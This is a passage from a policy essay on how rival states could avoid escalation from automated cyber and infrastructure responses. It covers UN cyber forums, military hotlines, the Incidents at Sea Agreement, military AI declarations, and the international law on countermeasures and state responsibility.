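The Open-Ended Working Group, which negotiated the directory, finished in 2025. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that the General Assembly set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, by resolution 80/16. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarizes the forum's first full session, held from 20 to 24 July 2026. Two groups were to begin work in December, including one, led by Australia and Egypt, on threats to critical infrastructure.

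The forum inherited eight voluntary confidence-building measures, including naming a contact, sharing national strategies, holding exercises and exchanging good practice on protecting infrastructure. None mentions automated responses. Secrecy limited what the negotiators could agree on. Dominioni found that a few states proposed openness about cyber capabilities but no others took up the idea. Even a shared glossary met open opposition.

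EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* warns that the new forum has inherited old divisions, including over whether existing rules are enough. The United States told the July session that it would not support language suggesting a need for new binding obligations. Algeria wanted a treaty, partly because of the speed of attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to consider whether existing law sufficiently protects people from increasingly autonomous cyber tools, or whether these tools need additional limits.

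Regional arrangements may suit A and B better. *Cyber confidence building measures*, published by interface, finds them especially durable and notes that their members often include neighbours with strained relations. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and 2016. They provide for contact points and consultations when an incident might cause tension. In July 2026, Albania said it reports regularly on two of the measures, and Serbia said it sponsors another, on national terminology.

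Limits, warning channels and agreements did not stop Russia from attacking Viasat's satellite network in 2022, and they could not have, because the attack was deliberate. They help only when both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding.

### Hotlines, answered and unanswered

A military hotline can be much faster than a directory. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes, the senior operations officers of India and Pakistan agreed by telephone to stop firing that afternoon. The United States and Russia opened a line in March 2022 to avoid clashes near Ukraine. By late November the two militaries had reportedly used it once, when American officers called about Russian operations near critical infrastructure.

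Governments sometimes don't answer calls during a crisis. After a US surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. North Korea stopped answering its lines to the South in April 2023. The official receiving the call may have no authority to speak, or the government may be refusing to answer as a protest. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis safeguards mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

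A may also stay silent because its system acted automatically and its duty officer does not know that anything has happened. Authorizing officers in advance to give a holding answer, such as "We are checking, and will call again in thirty minutes," would help. B's officials would have to know that this answer is routine and not an evasion.

A dedicated hotline with codes agreed in peacetime is harder to fake than a video call. But both governments must exempt it from their automatic defences, or filters that tighten in response to each other could cut it off.

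### Announcing things in advance

A state cannot give advance notice of a cutoff that its program will decide on in milliseconds. It can only announce the rule the program follows. Advance notice is more useful for actions that people plan, such as military exercises.

The Vienna Document, which the OSCE's members last revised in 2011, requires 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. If commanders call an exercise without warning their own forces, notice is due only when it begins. A member can also ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the reply is due within 48 hours. Ukraine did this in February 2022 over the Russian forces near its border. Russia gave no proper answer and invaded about two weeks after the request. The procedure did not prevent the invasion, but Russia's refusal to explain was useful evidence of its intentions, because a government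 that is only holding an exercise has more reason to explain itself.

These thresholds apply to troops and weapons, so they would not cover the 2,400 tonnes of fuel that A's software sent to the coast. A could tell B that its depots restock automatically when patrols increase, and let B's attachés visit one. This would reveal something about A's stocks, and a government that expected war would probably refuse to do it.

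A warning also has to reach the people who monitor for attacks. Norway told Russia before it launched a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach Russia's radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert went up to President Yeltsin.

Satellite operators have gone furthest in letting machines exchange notices. In its complaint, China said the second Starlink satellite's strategy was unknown. A published plan would have addressed this. Operators of reconnaissance satellites will not publish their paths, but they could promise not to maneuver during a particular close approach, as NASA and China have asked of each other. That would reveal far less than a full schedule.

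### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best precedent for an agreement between armed rivals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in Moscow in May 1972. In the 1960s their warships had followed each other closely, steered at each other to see which would turn away first, and sometimes collided. The US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967.

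It works through a short list of rules for ships and aircraft that meet on or over the high seas:

- Ships keep clear of each other and follow the international rules for preventing collisions.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- They do not shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge.
- They use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
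- Each side gives several days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping.
- Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to review them.

Nearly all the acts the agreement forbids are non-lethal. Shining a searchlight or pointing a gun at a ship kills nobody, but the ship's captain might misread either act and fire.

By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The agreement may not account for the whole decline, because relations were already improving when the navies signed it, but they kept it going after relations worsened again over Afghanistan. It could not restrain a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, for example, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet-claimed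 waters in the Black Sea.

The agreement needs no inspectors because both captains can see when somebody breaks a rule. Relying on visible violations is probably the best answer to the objection that nobody can verify limits on software. Neither A nor B could ever be sure what code the other was running, but B can easily tell whether its readings have stopped and whether a notice has arrived.

### Extending the idea to machines

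In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on the same model for autonomous military systems. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and other vehicles behave near foreign forces. They also suggested marking these systems so that others know they are autonomous, and keeping them out of certain areas.

Such an agreement could forbid the underwater fleets from answering jamming with gunfire. A would not have had to disclose anything about its sonar under this rule, but B could then have jammed the sonar without much fear of being fired on. The rules would also have to be more exact than those of 1972, because a captain can judge what it means to keep well clear, while the designer of an automated system needs a distance in metres.

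An autonomous incidents agreement of this kind would not cover a civilian grid. The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, between the United States and the Soviet Union, comes closer to the acts in question. It deals with lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, and with harmful interference in command and control networks. A side that detects such interference may tell the other, which must end it quickly if it finds that its own forces are responsible.

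That procedure suits automated systems because it does not depend on intent. B could ask A to restore the link without first deciding whether A meant to cut it, and A could restore it without admitting to anything. A modern version for shared infrastructure could add automatic notices, an exempt hotline and a yearly meeting of the engineers.

### What the agreements on military AI cover

Governments have adopted several statements on military AI since 2023, and most are broad enough to include some non-lethal systems.

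| Measure | Does it cover non-lethal automation? |
|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy (2023) | Yes, within armed forces, including decision support and administrative software |
| REAIM summits on responsible military AI (The Hague 2023, Seoul 2024, A Coruña 2026) | Yes in principle, within armed forces |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain (2024) | Yes in general terms, but it mainly calls for discussion |
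| US–China statement by Presidents Biden and Xi (November 2024) | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| The UN's eight cyber measures | Cyber incidents generally, with no mention of automation |

All of these are voluntary. The Political Declaration has the most practical content, calling on states to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration would apply to an army's restocking software but not to A's civilian grid operator, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final text, and the United States and China did not. None of the measures sets a rule for what a program may do to a neighbour's data or power.

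The separate UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons leave out non-lethal responses by definition.

### When the law lets a state answer

The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states, but preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. So two governments can apply different thresholds to the same event. The loss of a data link falls below both thresholds, but a long blackout that kills hospital patients might not.

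Below that threshold, a state may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits against a state that broke its obligations first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. It must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must first call on the other to stop. It must also give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may skip this notice if it must act urgently to protect its rights. Britain goes further and holds that a state need not always give prior notice when it responds to a covert cyber operation.

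A strike-back program would struggle to meet these conditions because it acts without first making a demand and can't determine whether a state is responsible for the attack. The state that takes a countermeasure bears the risk of being wrong about who is responsible. If criminals had routed their attack through a computer in Snowden's hospital, Russia would not have been responsible merely because the computer was there. Disabling it would probably have been unlawful, even if the attack had been traced accurately.

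Cutting a link at one's own end is much easier to defend. A needs no excuse unless a treaty obliges it to supply the readings. If there is such a treaty, A might plead necessity, but only if the cut was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously damage an essential interest of B's. That plea would be weaker if A could have taken the milder step of blocking commands while still sending readings.

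### How careful a state has to be

The law gives less guidance on honest mistakes. Deeks finds almost nothing written on how careful a state must be when it lets a machine use force in self-defence. The Charter could be read as making a state responsible for every mistaken use of force, however careful it was. Deeks tentatively prefers a test of good faith and objective reasonableness, under which a mistake would not break the law if the state had judged the facts honestly and a reasonable state could have made the same error. The United States took a similar position after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree.

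Deeks argues that before deploying an autonomous system, a reasonable state would go beyond its ordinary testing. It would require very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it, and run it against an opposing autonomous system. If states thought reasonableness did not require this much, she would have them adopt a stricter standard, "abundance of caution". A state whose system erred would have to show that it had been careful enough, and might owe compensation even if it had been.

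The standard handles sabotage sensibly. The owner is probably responsible if a rival corrupted the system's training data before the final tests, because good tests should have exposed the problem. If the rival broke in after the tests despite reasonable security, the owner has a better defence.

Deeks hopes that agreeing on a standard in advance would make victims react more predictably, so that fewer accidents turn into wars. But B's leaders would have to respond long before anyone could judge A's testing. Investigators took almost 11 months to explain the Iberian blackout fully, for example. A prior promise of compensation might still help B's leaders to wait, because they could tell their parliament that A would have to pay.

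Her standard concerns the use of force, so it would not cover cutting a data link. Governments could still apply it to lesser acts, where its test against an opposing system would be especially useful. A and B could run such a test together on copies of their programs, with the secret detection rules removed, to see how each program responds when the other blocks its traffic.

### The company in the middle

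Nearly every measure described so far is weaker because private companies run much of the infrastructure. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that UN cyber norms address how states behave, while private operators will run most automated defences. If a company owns A's grid and acted without government instructions, its program's actions generally do not legally count as A's. B might then have no direct claim against A, only the weaker complaint that A failed to prevent harm from its territory.

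Warning channels between governments also depend on companies reporting what they know. Even with a perfect line between Washington and Canberra, Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach sooner unless OpenAI had told someone. Dominioni reports that China and the United States were among those cautious about proposals for private-sector contact points. The UN's eighth measure only encourages partnerships between governments and companies.

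Governments can fix this part of the problem without a treaty. A could make the limits on automatic action a condition of its grid operator's licence. The licence could also require the operator to notify B's control room immediately and to call A's own government within minutes. Without that call, A's ministers may first learn of the cut from B's government, which assumes they ordered it.
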